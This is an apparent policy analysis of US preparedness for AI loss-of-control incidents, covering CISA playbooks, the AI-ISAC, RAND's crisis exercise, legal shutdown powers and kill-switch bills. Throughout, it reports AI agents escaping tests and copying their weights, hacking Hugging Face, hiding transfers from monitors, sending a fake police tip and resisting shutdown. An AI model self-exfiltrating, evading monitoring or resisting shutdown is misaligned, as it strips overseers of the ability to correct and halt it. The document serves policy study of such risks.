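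CISA published two response playbooks for civilian federal agencies in November 2021, one for cyber incidents and one for software vulnerabilities. The first covers preparation, detection, containment, removal of the intruder, recovery and a later review. An agency that followed it would isolate an infected machine, clean it and restore it from a safe backup, which wouldn't help much if an AI agent had already copied its weights to another company's server.

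CISA (2025) also released an AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, written for its partnership with private companies. It grew out of two tabletop exercises in 2024. Axios' *CISA names first-ever chief AI officer* (2024) describes the earlier one as the first AI exercise between the government and the private sector. The playbook describes voluntary ways to share information about threats to AI systems. It would help a company decide what to report to CISA, but it does not cover how officials would take over the response.

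Federal guidance in October 2026 addressed loss of control more directly. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, reports ten voluntary practices from the standards agency, CISA and the National Security Agency, ranging from preparation to reporting. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, describes joint advice to developers to write "shut down policies" that govern when to take a model or test offline. Under this advice, executives should take part in decisions to pause or restart a project after hearing about the risks. Testers should search for hidden ways an agent could persist or communicate with other systems, and should not rely on AI alone to monitor AI.

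These would be sensible to include in a company's playbook. The government would still need its own playbook, because a developer's shutdown policy cannot determine which official should take charge if the developer's executives disagree with the government or with each other.

### What the AI Action Plan promised

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs the standards agency, including CAISI, to work with AI and cybersecurity companies so that standards, response methods and the equipment of emergency teams cover AI. It also calls for revising CISA's 2021 playbooks to require a federal agency's security chief to consult its chief AI officer and, where appropriate, CAISI.

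It is unclear whether CISA has made those changes. Even if it has, they would mainly help agencies with AI systems on their own networks. For example, if somebody hijacked a chatbot at the Department of Agriculture, the security chief would know to call the AI specialists. The playbooks do not bind private developers, who are more likely to have a dangerous unreleased model.

MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a workshop with more than 400 participants and NIST's plan to update its main guide to incident response. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI. A possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that cause harm. NIST also plans separate voluntary principles for highly capable agents that act outside their assigned task during training or testing, the stage at which the July 2026 escape happened.

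Workshop participants warned that agent failures may happen faster than people can respond. They also wanted clear responsibilities across vendors and access to useful evidence. The case of the 40 copies would require both. The agency plans tabletop exercises and a group on monitoring and containing agents. Most of this was still only planned 16 months after the Action Plan, and private companies don't have to follow a standards agency's guidance.

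### Whether the AI-ISAC exists

An information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC, lets companies in one sector exchange threat warnings with each other and with the government. Banks, hospitals and water companies have them. The Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC to spread AI security warnings across critical infrastructure. The plan assigned this work to the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

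The government's AI-ISAC does not appear to exist yet, so there is no membership list to judge. In February 2026, Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* quoted Andersen calling it "a pre-decisional memo", and he knew of no completion date. Officials were considering several options and did not want to duplicate what private companies already had. They had not settled how to divide leadership between government and industry.

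A private body called AI-ISAC exists, separate from the center in the Action Plan. EIN Presswire's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) announced its opening at the headquarters of an association of information-sharing groups in Florida. An official searching online during a crisis could easily contact the wrong center.

The government has built a narrower system, Gold Eagle, which is a clearinghouse for software weaknesses that AI finds. It opened in July 2026 under Executive Order 14409. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon manage it, and companies take part voluntarily. Staff check that a reported weakness is real and not a duplicate, then help the software's maker and users fix it. CISA uses an existing Carnegie Mellon platform to disclose the details.

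The White House would not name the companies involved, but described them as "open-source software partners and American critical infrastructure companies" (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* reports that leading AI developers and makers of open-source models are also involved, but does not name them.

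Gold Eagle could make an escape less damaging, because an agent would find fewer unpatched machines to break into. But it has no obvious channel for reporting that a model has copied itself and that nobody can find all the copies. An AI-ISAC could share such reports if its members agreed beforehand on what to include. At a minimum, the other companies would need the model's identifying files, the accounts it had used and the time of the last confirmed copy.

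Companies also want legal protection before they share such details. CNAS (2026) observed that the administration's approach relied heavily on the voluntary cooperation that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 makes possible. The act protects companies when they monitor their networks in ways that might otherwise break wiretapping rules. It was due to expire in December 2026, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. At the task force's November meeting, officials discussed ways to let infrastructure owners report attacks and weaknesses without fearing legal consequences.

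The Department of Homeland Security had already replaced an older council for such conversations with one called ANCHOR-CI. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* explains that the new charter omits liability protections that had let executives discuss incidents without worrying about antitrust law or regulators. A lawyer at an AI company could therefore advise saying nothing on a group call until the company knew more. That silence could delay an emergency response by several hours, even if everyone on the call meant to help.

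### The six CNAS recommendations

Egan and colleagues made six recommendations for improving the response to AI incidents:

- build stronger links among the agencies and outside groups that would respond;
- have AI companies and experts help update CISA's playbooks;
- include the AI industry in the AI-ISAC;
- hold regular tabletop exercises with government, companies and nonprofits;
- set up a way to review incidents and learn from them;
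- work with other countries, including adversaries, on how to respond to an incident in real time.

The third matters because an ISAC for infrastructure sectors could easily end up consisting mostly of banks and power companies. A bank can report that an agent is attacking it, but usually only the developer can say which version of the model is responsible and whether it has behaved this way before.

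The fifth is probably the most neglected. In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security removed every member of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had investigated major hacks. After the July escape, OpenAI invited METR and Redwood to conduct the outside investigation. A permanent board could compare incidents at different companies without depending on an invitation, but it would still need a reliable way to obtain the logs.

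CNAS's executive summary gives few details for turning the list into a plan. It does not name an organizer for the exercises, specify how often the "regular" exercises should happen or propose a budget. Egan and colleagues similarly criticize the Action Plan as a high-level blueprint with open questions about authority. Agencies could fill most of these gaps cheaply. For example, CISA and CAISI could run two exercises a year and tell Congress within 60 days which problems they had fixed. Deciding whether the exercises should rehearse a cyberattack at all is harder.

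### Whether cyber plans bring the wrong people

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a security think tank in Canberra, published *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026) on its commentary site, The Strategist. The article argues that an AI emergency would fit poorly into Australia's cyber arrangements, which define a cyber incident as something that affects the "confidentiality, integrity or availability" of systems or data. A model that coaches someone to make a biological weapon affects none of these, and one that evades its operator and copies itself may not either.

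Calling a loss-of-control event a cyber incident would put Australia's cybersecurity minister in charge, with the Department of Home Affairs coordinating. The Strategist warns that this would create uncertainty about who leads and bring in the wrong people with the wrong playbook. AI developers, data center operators and AI safety experts are mostly unfamiliar with Australia's emergency system. They should meet the people who run it before a crisis and agree on who can authorize steps such as restricting access to a model or returning to an earlier version.

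The example of the 40 copies shows why it matters who is invited to the call. There is no intruder to find, no stolen password to reset and perhaps no weakness to patch, so a cyber team's usual steps may not apply. The researcher who trained the agent might be the most useful person on the call, because she can say whether it is likely to make more copies when it notices that some have disappeared, but she would not be on a normal cyber contact list.

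According to The Strategist, China is the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis. China's emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks, and national guidelines describe severity levels and a four-phase response. These documents show that a government can include AI in its emergency plans, but not that the plan would work.

There is a decent case for extending cyber plans instead. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, from the information technology industry's center, IT-ISAC, recommends that the government use existing centers to share information about AI threats. Those centers already have members and working contacts, whereas a new body would have to persuade busy companies to join. For its victim, Hugging Face, the July escape also became an ordinary hack, and the company needed people who knew how to stop an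 intrusion.

CISA's experience partly supports this argument. Its *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) concludes that AI tools that automate parts of a hacking campaign increase the speed and scale of attacks without changing attackers' techniques or the weaknesses they target. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* lists familiar remedies, including exercising response plans, naming staff authorized to contain an attack and preserving evidence quickly. These would all help with a runaway agent too, but CISA's alert covers people using AI to attack others, so it doesn't settle what to do when nobody is directing the agent.

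It would probably be best to add an AI section to the existing cyber plan. The same duty desk could take the first call, and the developer's researchers, CAISI and the cloud providers would join as soon as anyone suspected a loss of control. The standards agency's planned two-part guide would suit this arrangement, but officials may not know in the first few hours which part applies. RAND built an exercise around that problem.

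### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, October 2025) reports the results of a crisis exercise that RAND ran four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Each two-hour run simulated a meeting of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president. A facilitator played the national security advisor, and the players represented government departments.

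The four runs had 50 players in total, with 11 to 14 in each. Seventeen were current or former government principals or staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix of players varied widely between runs. Everyone in the fourth was a current or former official, while nine of the 12 players in the third were junior analysts.

In the first turn, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players had to decide how to respond, whether to shut down digital systems and how to prevent another attack.

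The second turn takes place a week later. Intelligence officials confirm that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide, are taking control of factories, and do not communicate with anyone. The players must reconsider their earlier advice and recommend what to do next.

In every run, the players' first-turn argument depended on who was to blame. Players said a Chinese attack would be an act of war and would call for military steps to prevent further Chinese action, such as around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, the United States would want China in a broad coalition, and if it was an AI agent, the two countries would have to cooperate quickly to lock down networks. The players thought it would be very hard to mobilize against China while asking for its help, so an early mistake could ruin the later response.

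They looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defenses of infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers the attacker might have reached, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These steps are good candidates for the first page of a playbook, because officials can start them before the intelligence agencies agree on who was responsible.

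All four groups also wanted to shut down infected machines, but doubted that the government could do it selectively. They did not know which machines were in use, which were most vulnerable or how to reach all the companies that made them, some of which would be abroad. A few players wanted physical switches, since an agent that controlled a robot might also control its software switch. Two groups worried that building shutdown switches into so many products would create security and civil rights problems.

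In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the rogue agent but didn't know how. Suggestions ranged from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over an area. At least some players in every run also wanted AI research to continue during the attack, because they expected to need AI for defense. Continuing research could conflict with isolating data centers, and somebody would have to decide which machines to spare.

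Two groups discussed the public's role at length but could not agree on it. Some players thought civilians might help by destroying dangerous machines, as in a civil defense campaign. Others replied that vigilantes could wreck equipment the country needed and make the crisis worse. Both groups agreed that the government needed a message, but officials would find it difficult to prepare one until they had decided whether to tell people to unplug a robot or leave it alone.

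One group noticed that the agent had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications. These players wanted a secure backup, since a contact list would be of little use if they couldn't trust the phones. Players in all four runs wanted backups for critical infrastructure and a private channel to China that the governments would set up beforehand. They also wanted to be able to analyze an unfamiliar AI model quickly. Many noted that most of the specialists work for private companies, so the government might need a standing arrangement to borrow them.

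### What the exercise can and cannot establish

The exercise is good evidence of what capable people would ask for with little time to prepare. All four groups asked for better attribution and more precise ways to shut machines down. The groups had different mixes of experience, so the result is less likely to reflect one group's habits. The requests also give agencies practical things to check, such as whether CISA has a current list of the most vulnerable systems.

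Like the story by Wasil and colleagues, the exercise cannot show how likely such a crisis is. It also doesn't test whether officials would recognize a loss of control in time. Players are told in the second turn that AI agents are responsible, which might be the hardest thing to find out in a real crisis. By then the agents have also spread around the world, so the scenario skips the first few hours, when there might still be only 40 copies.

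The players in RAND's exercise could not operate real systems or contact real companies. A group could therefore recommend a targeted shutdown without discovering practical obstacles, such as a data center's night manager not having the password. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs, and its report does not compare the four final recommendations that groups made to the president. Readers therefore cannot use it to judge whether former officials chose better or worse than junior analysts.

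The exercise was also limited by who was invited. RAND invited officials from the defense, state, treasury and commerce departments and the intelligence community, along with outside analysts from universities and think tanks. It does not mention inviting anyone from Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, or from an AI company. The players asked for better coordination with private companies, but apparently none of the companies concerned took part. Future runs could include a developer and a cloud provider. RAND already plans to give players better attribution tools, as well as draft playbooks to critique.

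Fewer details of other exercises are public. The CISA exercises of 2024 led to a collaboration guide, and the two run by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues exposed a gap in participants' knowledge. These results are enough to justify more exercises. A better test would have real duty officers phone real companies outside working hours, and would measure how long they took to reach someone who could stop a model.

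### Resilience when the cause is unknown

The RAND players spent much of their time trying to identify the attacker. Jackson's RAND paper of July 2026 suggests preparing in ways that usually don't depend on knowing who the attacker is. A water company that can run its pumps by hand will cope better whether the cause is a foreign army, a criminal or an AI agent.

Jackson borrows the idea of "normal accidents" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems with many closely connected parts, because two small failures can combine in a way nobody foresaw. Jackson expects AI agents to make this worse, since they act quickly and people are adding them to systems that are already complicated. He thinks prevention alone will not be enough.

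He suggests that individuals could keep some money in an account that their AI agent cannot reach. Companies could limit how many orders an agent may place in an hour. Infrastructure operators could keep manual controls and older equipment working, despite the cost. Local emergency managers could find out which nearby firms use AI in ways that might affect outsiders, and ask those firms to call when something starts to go wrong. At the national level, information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) could share warnings.

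Jackson also gives governments that mainly want to win the AI race a reason to prepare. In one of his illustrations, a country that gets advanced AI second overtakes the leader because its accidents cost 5 percent less. To use invented figures, if AI brings a country $100 billion a year in benefits but causes $103 billion in damage, cutting the damage by 5 percent turns a $3 billion loss into a gain of about $2 billion. The result depends on benefits and damage being that close, and the 5 percent is an assumption, but the argument is a useful reply to anyone who thinks preparedness only slows a country down.

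Resilience has a limit for loss of control. Jackson sets aside the most extreme scenarios, and a spare bank account would not stop an agent that was still copying itself. Manual controls could give people more time to find the copies. They would also make officials more willing to disconnect a suspicious system, because doing so would no longer cut off a city's water.

Data centers are a particular problem because many customers may share one building. Jackson wants operators to be able to isolate one customer's AI system without shutting down other customers' systems, but the design of these centers makes it hard to identify a single misbehaving system. He warns that finding the right system to switch off in time could be impossible unless responders and local AI companies have prepared together.

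Legal authority is also uncertain. A fire crew may have clear authority to cut power to a burning building, but Jackson expects it to be much more complicated to cut power to a data center suspected of being the source of an agent disrupting the local grid. He advises state and local governments to check their existing powers beforehand, so that emergency managers do not have to negotiate with several companies while the damage spreads.

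## Legal power to order an AI system halted

Jackson's advice to check existing powers in advance applies to the federal government as much as to cities and states. No federal statute expressly lets an official order a private company to switch off an AI model. That gap would hardly matter if the company with the 40 escaped copies wanted to stop them, because it could shut down its own servers and ask the cloud providers to wipe theirs. Officials would need a legal power if the company refused, disputed the facts or wanted to keep its customers online.

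The president cannot order an AI system halted without a statute that authorizes it. In 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that he lacked the authority. In an AI emergency, government lawyers would therefore look for an older statute that they could interpret broadly enough to cover the order.

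### Older laws that officials might try

The Defense Production Act lets the president prioritize defense orders and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense, which includes protecting critical infrastructure. Under Commerce Department rules, an allocation order can direct a company to take or refrain from certain actions. A lawyer could base a halt order on the word "refrain", but Congress wrote the law mainly to get things produced, and the company would argue that it was never meant for stopping a dangerous product. A safer use would be to make cloud providers prioritize government work such as a search for escaped copies of the system. The powers lapsed in September 2025, so officials would also have to check that they were back in force. The maximum penalty for defying an order is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, which would do little to deter a large AI company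 but might deter its executives.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the basis for most American sanctions. It lets the president block transactions and freeze property after declaring a national emergency, but the threat must come wholly or largely from abroad and the property must involve a foreign interest. If a California company built a model and lost control of it in California, the first condition would probably not be met. The act is more useful if a foreign state steals the weights or a copy reaches a server overseas, because the government could then bar Americans from doing business with a host that refused to delete the model. The act also protects the exchange of "informational materials", and a company could argue that this covers a model's weights or its answers.

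Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close radio stations in a national emergency, but closing wired networks requires a war or the threat of one, and a runaway AI agent is neither. Even if a court read the section broadly enough to include a runaway agent, it covers communications, not the computers that run a model. Officials could disconnect a data center, which would also cut off its other customers, but they could not order anyone to stop the agent inside it.

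A federal judge can act quickly by issuing a temporary restraining order without hearing from the other side if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm, though the order normally expires within 14 days. But the government still needs a legal claim. In 2011 a federal court let the Justice Department run a substitute server that sent computers infected with the Coreflood malware a command to stop running it. The government's claims were fraud and illegal wiretapping by the people behind the malware. With the 40 copies, there may be nobody to accuse of similar wrongdoing. A state attorney general might do better by suing for public nuisance, an old and flexible claim against conduct that endangers the public, but would have to convince a judge that harm was coming when none had occurred.

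Governors have broader powers within their own states. The Cato Institute notes that many state emergency statutes, written with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind, define a disaster broadly enough to include any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. Once a governor declares an emergency, these laws often allow the state to suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property. California's statute lists cyberterrorism as a possible cause of an emergency, so the governor could make a fair case for taking control of a data center in Santa Clara. But if 30 of the 40 copies were in Virginia and Oregon, the order would not apply to them.

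Export controls are the only existing power that has come close to working as a kill switch. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality at scale, so it shut the models down globally, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarizes an essay by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein. He argues that the episode showed that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent standard for using it.

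The shutdown also resulted partly from how Anthropic identified its customers. A company that had checked every customer's nationality could have kept serving Americans. The order restricted who could use the models, so American employees could presumably have kept running them inside the company. Cutting off foreign customers would not stop an agent that had already copied itself elsewhere. The order is therefore good evidence that the US government can take a product off the market within days, but weak evidence that it can halt a system that has escaped.

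### Which companies the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

Infostart's *Vészféket kaphat a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) reports that Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed a dedicated shutdown power in July 2026, and that Lieu cited the Anthropic episode as an example. Their bill, H.R. 9917, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require large developers to keep the means to shut down their models. It would also let the secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of CISA, order them to do so. The company would carry out the order itself, as Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains. The government would have no shutdown button or direct access to the company's servers.

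A system counts as "covered technology" if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at prevailing American cloud prices, which the secretary would determine. Suppose, using invented figures, that a chip rents for $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Then $100 million buys 50 million hours, or about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, a little under the 10²⁶ in California's reporting law. If the rent fell to $1, the threshold would double in operations, and a model just above the old threshold could cease to be covered without any change to the law, unless the secretary used prices from the time of training.

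The company must also offer the technology to outsiders, through a hosted service for example, and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. This excludes a laboratory that has trained a billion-dollar model but sold nothing. It may also exclude new models. If "such technology" means the particular model, one released in January 2027 would have no revenue from 2026 and would not be covered until 2028, however much it earned in the meantime. A court might read the phrase more broadly, to cover a company's large models together, but Congress could easily settle this now.

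A company that only publishes its model weights for download would probably not be covered either, since it hosts nothing. The exemption for personal, academic and non-commercial use is less worrying, because few universities can spend $100 million on a model.

The secretary could close some of these gaps. Within 90 days of enactment and every year thereafter, the department would have to update the definitions of covered companies and technology, taking into account what the models can do, how their makers distribute the weights, and the burden on small businesses. The bill gives no similar power to revise the list of incidents that justify an order, which matters for the Hugging Face breach.

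### Required switches and permitted triggers

Every covered company would have to be able to stop a model from running, end users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down entirely. News accounts such as Anadolu Agency's also list throttling and switching off individual capabilities, but the text places these in a graduated framework that the secretary must consider but need not require. The framework would begin with measures such as slowing the model or giving it less computing power, and could include moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version.

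The graduated steps should be compulsory because they are the less disruptive, reversible measures that officials would want to use first. A company that had built only the four required switches could truthfully tell the department that it could not stop a model from running code without taking the whole product offline.

The secretary could issue an order after determining that one of four kinds of "covered incident" has occurred, outside structured testing:

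- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

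Only the second requires anyone to be hurt. The bill therefore allows much earlier action than California's reporting law. The 40 copies would probably qualify on two grounds, because the agent hid its transfers and obtained its own weights without authorization. The bill lists unauthorized access to weights as an example of a loss of control, along with altering safety restrictions, subverting a monitoring system and disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting.

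The fourth trigger, however, is too broad. An agent that archives somebody's email against her instructions has arguably pursued an unintended goal, and the definition doesn't require serious consequences. The CLTR observatory found cases like this on social media every month. Under the bill, each case involving a covered model could be grounds for an emergency order, and the company would have to report it to the department within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The main protection against overreaction is that any order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

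The 15-day reporting deadline is also hard to reconcile with an emergency power. A company could discover an escape on the first of the month and report it on the sixteenth without breaking the rule. The department could act sooner if a cloud provider or an employee alerted it, but nothing in the bill makes that likely.

### Why the Hugging Face breach may fall outside the bill

Lieu opened an op-ed, *AI is already too powerful* (2026), with OpenAI's models breaking out of a test and hacking into Hugging Face. His own bill might not have applied to that breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers systems a company offers to outsiders, and that the breach began in an internal evaluation using a model OpenAI had not released.

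A government lawyer could reply that OpenAI sold other models, so it might qualify as a covered company if "such technology" includes the whole model family. The lawyer could also argue that the intrusion happened outside the test, even though it started within one. The testing exclusion covers events inside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the bill defines red-teaming as work in a controlled environment, which did not include Hugging Face's servers. But the bill leaves "other structured testing" undefined, and OpenAI's lawyers would say that the models were doing an exercise from start to finish.

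The word "goal" poses a further problem. Adam Thierer, a technology fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that by most accounts the system was directed to do something and then did it. Lieu also describes the model as trying to pass the test it had been set. So the goal was OpenAI's, and only the method was unauthorized. The government could instead point to the restrictions the models evaded, or to any concealment, but it would have to argue this during the emergency.

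The same gap would affect smaller incidents. According to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026), Anthropic reported in October that a Claude agent had sent a fake homicide tip to the Philadelphia police during internal testing. The message reached the police even though the agent was being tested.

The secretary could extend coverage to unreleased models by rewriting the definition of a covered company or technology. But the testing exclusion is part of the definition of an incident, so only Congress could remove it. The narrower testing exception in the AI Incident Reporting Act would be a better template. Adding one sentence to specify that a test ends when the system leaves its test environment would fix most of the problem.

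### From the order to the appeal

Before issuing an order, the secretary must consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, but neither can veto it. The bill sets no time limit for the consultation and does not let the secretary skip it if one of them cannot be reached, so each department would need a deputy who can take the call at night.

The company must then preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied, all "as soon as practicable". Preserving the weights keeps the evidence and lets the company restart the model later, but somebody has to guard the weights because they are still dangerous. The department would check compliance through audits, data from the system or on-site inspections, and would send Congress a report on the order, with no stated deadline.

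The order binds only the company that operates the technology. In the case of the 40 copies, the secretary could tell the developer to shut down its agent but could not use the same order on the outside cloud providers, unless they were also covered companies. Someone would have to ask those providers to cooperate or go to court. This is probably the bill's most serious gap if an AI truly escapes. There are also technical obstacles. For example, the software around an agent may switch to another company's model, according to a law professor quoted in the Arizona Daily Star's *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet*.

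A company that objects has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and must obey the order in the meantime. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request is considered refused, so a company that uses its full 48 hours could wait a week from the order for a result. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill does not suspend the order during the court case, though the judges could presumably do so.

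The bill would fine companies up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, in each case after notice and the chance of a hearing. The smallest covered company earns $500 million a year from the technology, or about $1.4 million a day, so the larger fine could reach nearly 15 times that daily revenue. A company earning $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so paying the fine might be cheaper than closing, and the threat of a lawsuit by the attorney general, which the bill also allows, would matter more.

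All of this could be weakened by a clause under which a violation caused by a "technical defect" does not count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery. This is reasonable for a late form, but a company that received an order and found that its switch did not work could apparently spend a month repairing it without penalty. The clause should exclude emergency orders.

The bill does not create new liability for the harm a model causes, although FOX 13 Seattle reported that it would. Victims would have to rely on existing law.

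### The rival bills

The AI Emergency Button Act, from Sen. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to build a kill switch, but would let the company decide when to use it. FOX 13 Seattle quotes Kennedy as saying, "Don't put the federal government or any government in charge of the kill switch."

On September 16, 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Sen. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul feared an open-ended mandate covering search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis. He proposed a bipartisan study committee, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. Because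 there was no vote, the episode gives little indication of how many senators support the idea.

Paul's worry is reasonable for a bill without a clear size threshold. The House bill partly addresses it, since a hospital's prescribing tool would almost never earn $500 million from a covered model. But if the tool depends on such a model and the government shuts that model down, the doctors lose the tool. A backup requirement would help them more than an exemption.

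Kennedy's design avoids government abuse, and it would be enough if every company could be relied on to stop. It would not help in the scenario described by Wasil and colleagues, where the company's leaders control the switch and refuse to slow down.

The FRONTIER Act, whose reporting rules are stricter than the states', would also let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

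| Bill | Who could order a halt? | On what trigger? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of homeland security, through CISA | A covered incident that has already occurred | In the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26, 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer only | The developer's own judgment | Blocked from fast passage in the Senate on September 16, 2026 |
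| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk from a company's actions | Introduced in the House in July 2026; Rep. Trahan proposed changes in November |

The FRONTIER Act is better suited to a dangerous model still in the laboratory, because it allows the government to halt development before an incident occurs. It also gives the decision to the department that contains CAISI. However, an order requires a prediction, which a company could dispute more easily than an observable event such as a deleted log. The ideal law would probably combine this approach with the Kill Switch Act's, allowing an order either after one of that act's observable events or when CAISI confirms imminent danger.

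None of these powers seemed close to becoming law as 2026 ended. PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation, listed at least 11 cosponsors for the Kill Switch Act by October 5, two of them Republicans. Lieu told Bloomberg Government in November that Congress could pass it before the session ends on January 3. If it doesn't, he will have to reintroduce it, but as the fourth-ranking Democrat in a House his party controls.

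States could write their own rules while Congress debates. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu would reject a federal law that prevented states from going further. A state might reasonably want its own power to order a halt, particularly California, whose SB 53 requires reports but provides no way to order containment.

### Limits on triggers, scope and duration

The Cato Institute accepts that an AI emergency could happen and that a governor may need special powers to deal with it. It wants legislatures to limit those powers beforehand, while nobody is tempted to abuse them. It cites the COVID-19 pandemic, when the Michigan Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend an emergency indefinitely, and Pennsylvania's voters in 2021 capped emergency declarations at 21 days unless the legislature agreed to more. Both changes came after governors had used the powers,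 which in Cato's view made the reforms reactive and needlessly partisan.

Cato proposes an objective trigger for declaring an AI emergency. A surge of public anxiety or a company's internal warning should not be enough without independent scrutiny, and a technical body separate from the company could decide whether the trigger has been met. The declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, such as 14 days. If approved, it would expire after a fixed time, and each renewal would require a new vote and new evidence. Legislatures would also list the powers available for AI incidents and exclude the most sweeping, such as commandeering property.

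Cato's tests, though written about governors, are useful for judging the Kill Switch Act. The bill does fairly well on scope because an order applies to one company, must be proportionate, and cannot suspend unrelated laws or seize a data center. It is weaker on triggers because the secretary alone decides whether an incident has occurred. Consultation with the Commerce Department might bring in CAISI's testers, but the bill does not require anyone independent to look at the logs.

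The bill sets no limit on how long an order lasts. The company gets only one stated chance to ask for reconsideration, and Congress receives a report but no vote. A model could stay offline for a year after engineers had found and fixed the fault, unless the secretary lifted the order or a court intervened. A secretary could also use an open-ended order to punish a company.

Cato seems right that none of its limits would stop an official from acting in the first hours, before a legislature could meet. An order could take effect on the secretary's word and expire after 72 hours unless an independent technical body confirmed the incident. A confirmed order could then expire after 14 days unless Congress or a court approved it. Cato's suggested example of a trigger, an AI-caused disruption of the power grid, is the only part of its advice that fits loss of control badly, because officials would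 have to wait for serious damage before acting.

### Who should decide

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) criticize lawmakers for wanting kill switches while leaving dangerously unclear who decides to use them, what they shut off and when that is justified. This criticism applies more to Congress as a whole than to Lieu and Moran, whose bill names an official, lists the actions and defines the incidents, though some of the definitions are poor. Across the three bills, however, the decision could belong to Homeland Security, Commerce or the company itself.

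Each option has a weakness. The developer knows the most about the system but also has the most to lose from stopping it. CISA, which would handle the matter for homeland security, has lost many of its key experts. The Commerce Department has the staff who test AI systems, but part of its job is to promote American business.

The president can also fire either secretary at will. WLRN reports that in September Donald Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". A secretary who agreed with him would be slow to sign an order, and one who disagreed might worry about being fired for signing it. An official who refuses to use the power is as much of a problem for preparedness as one who uses it too readily, though most of the debate is about the latter. A law could reduce the risk of refusal by requiring the secretary to make a written decision within a few hours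 whenever CAISI reports that a system is out of control. The secretary could still say no, but would have to give reasons to Congress.

### Misuse and false assurance

Thierer thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could immediately use such a law to solve a cyber intrusion or a similar problem. He considers it far more likely that officials would misuse it or cause problems nobody can foresee. The Anthropic order gives some support to his fear, because the government stretched a power over foreign access into a worldwide shutdown.

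The bill's supporters can cite the same episode in its favor, because officials already have a rough kill switch in export law and refusing to pass a better one would not take that power away. The Kill Switch Act would at least add named triggers, proportionality, a report to Congress and court review. An endorsement published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu makes the more basic point that "no law guarantees" developers can actually shut down a system that slips out of human control. That is true however little one trusts federal officials, and Kennedy's bill shows that Congress could require a kill switch without giving the government control of it.

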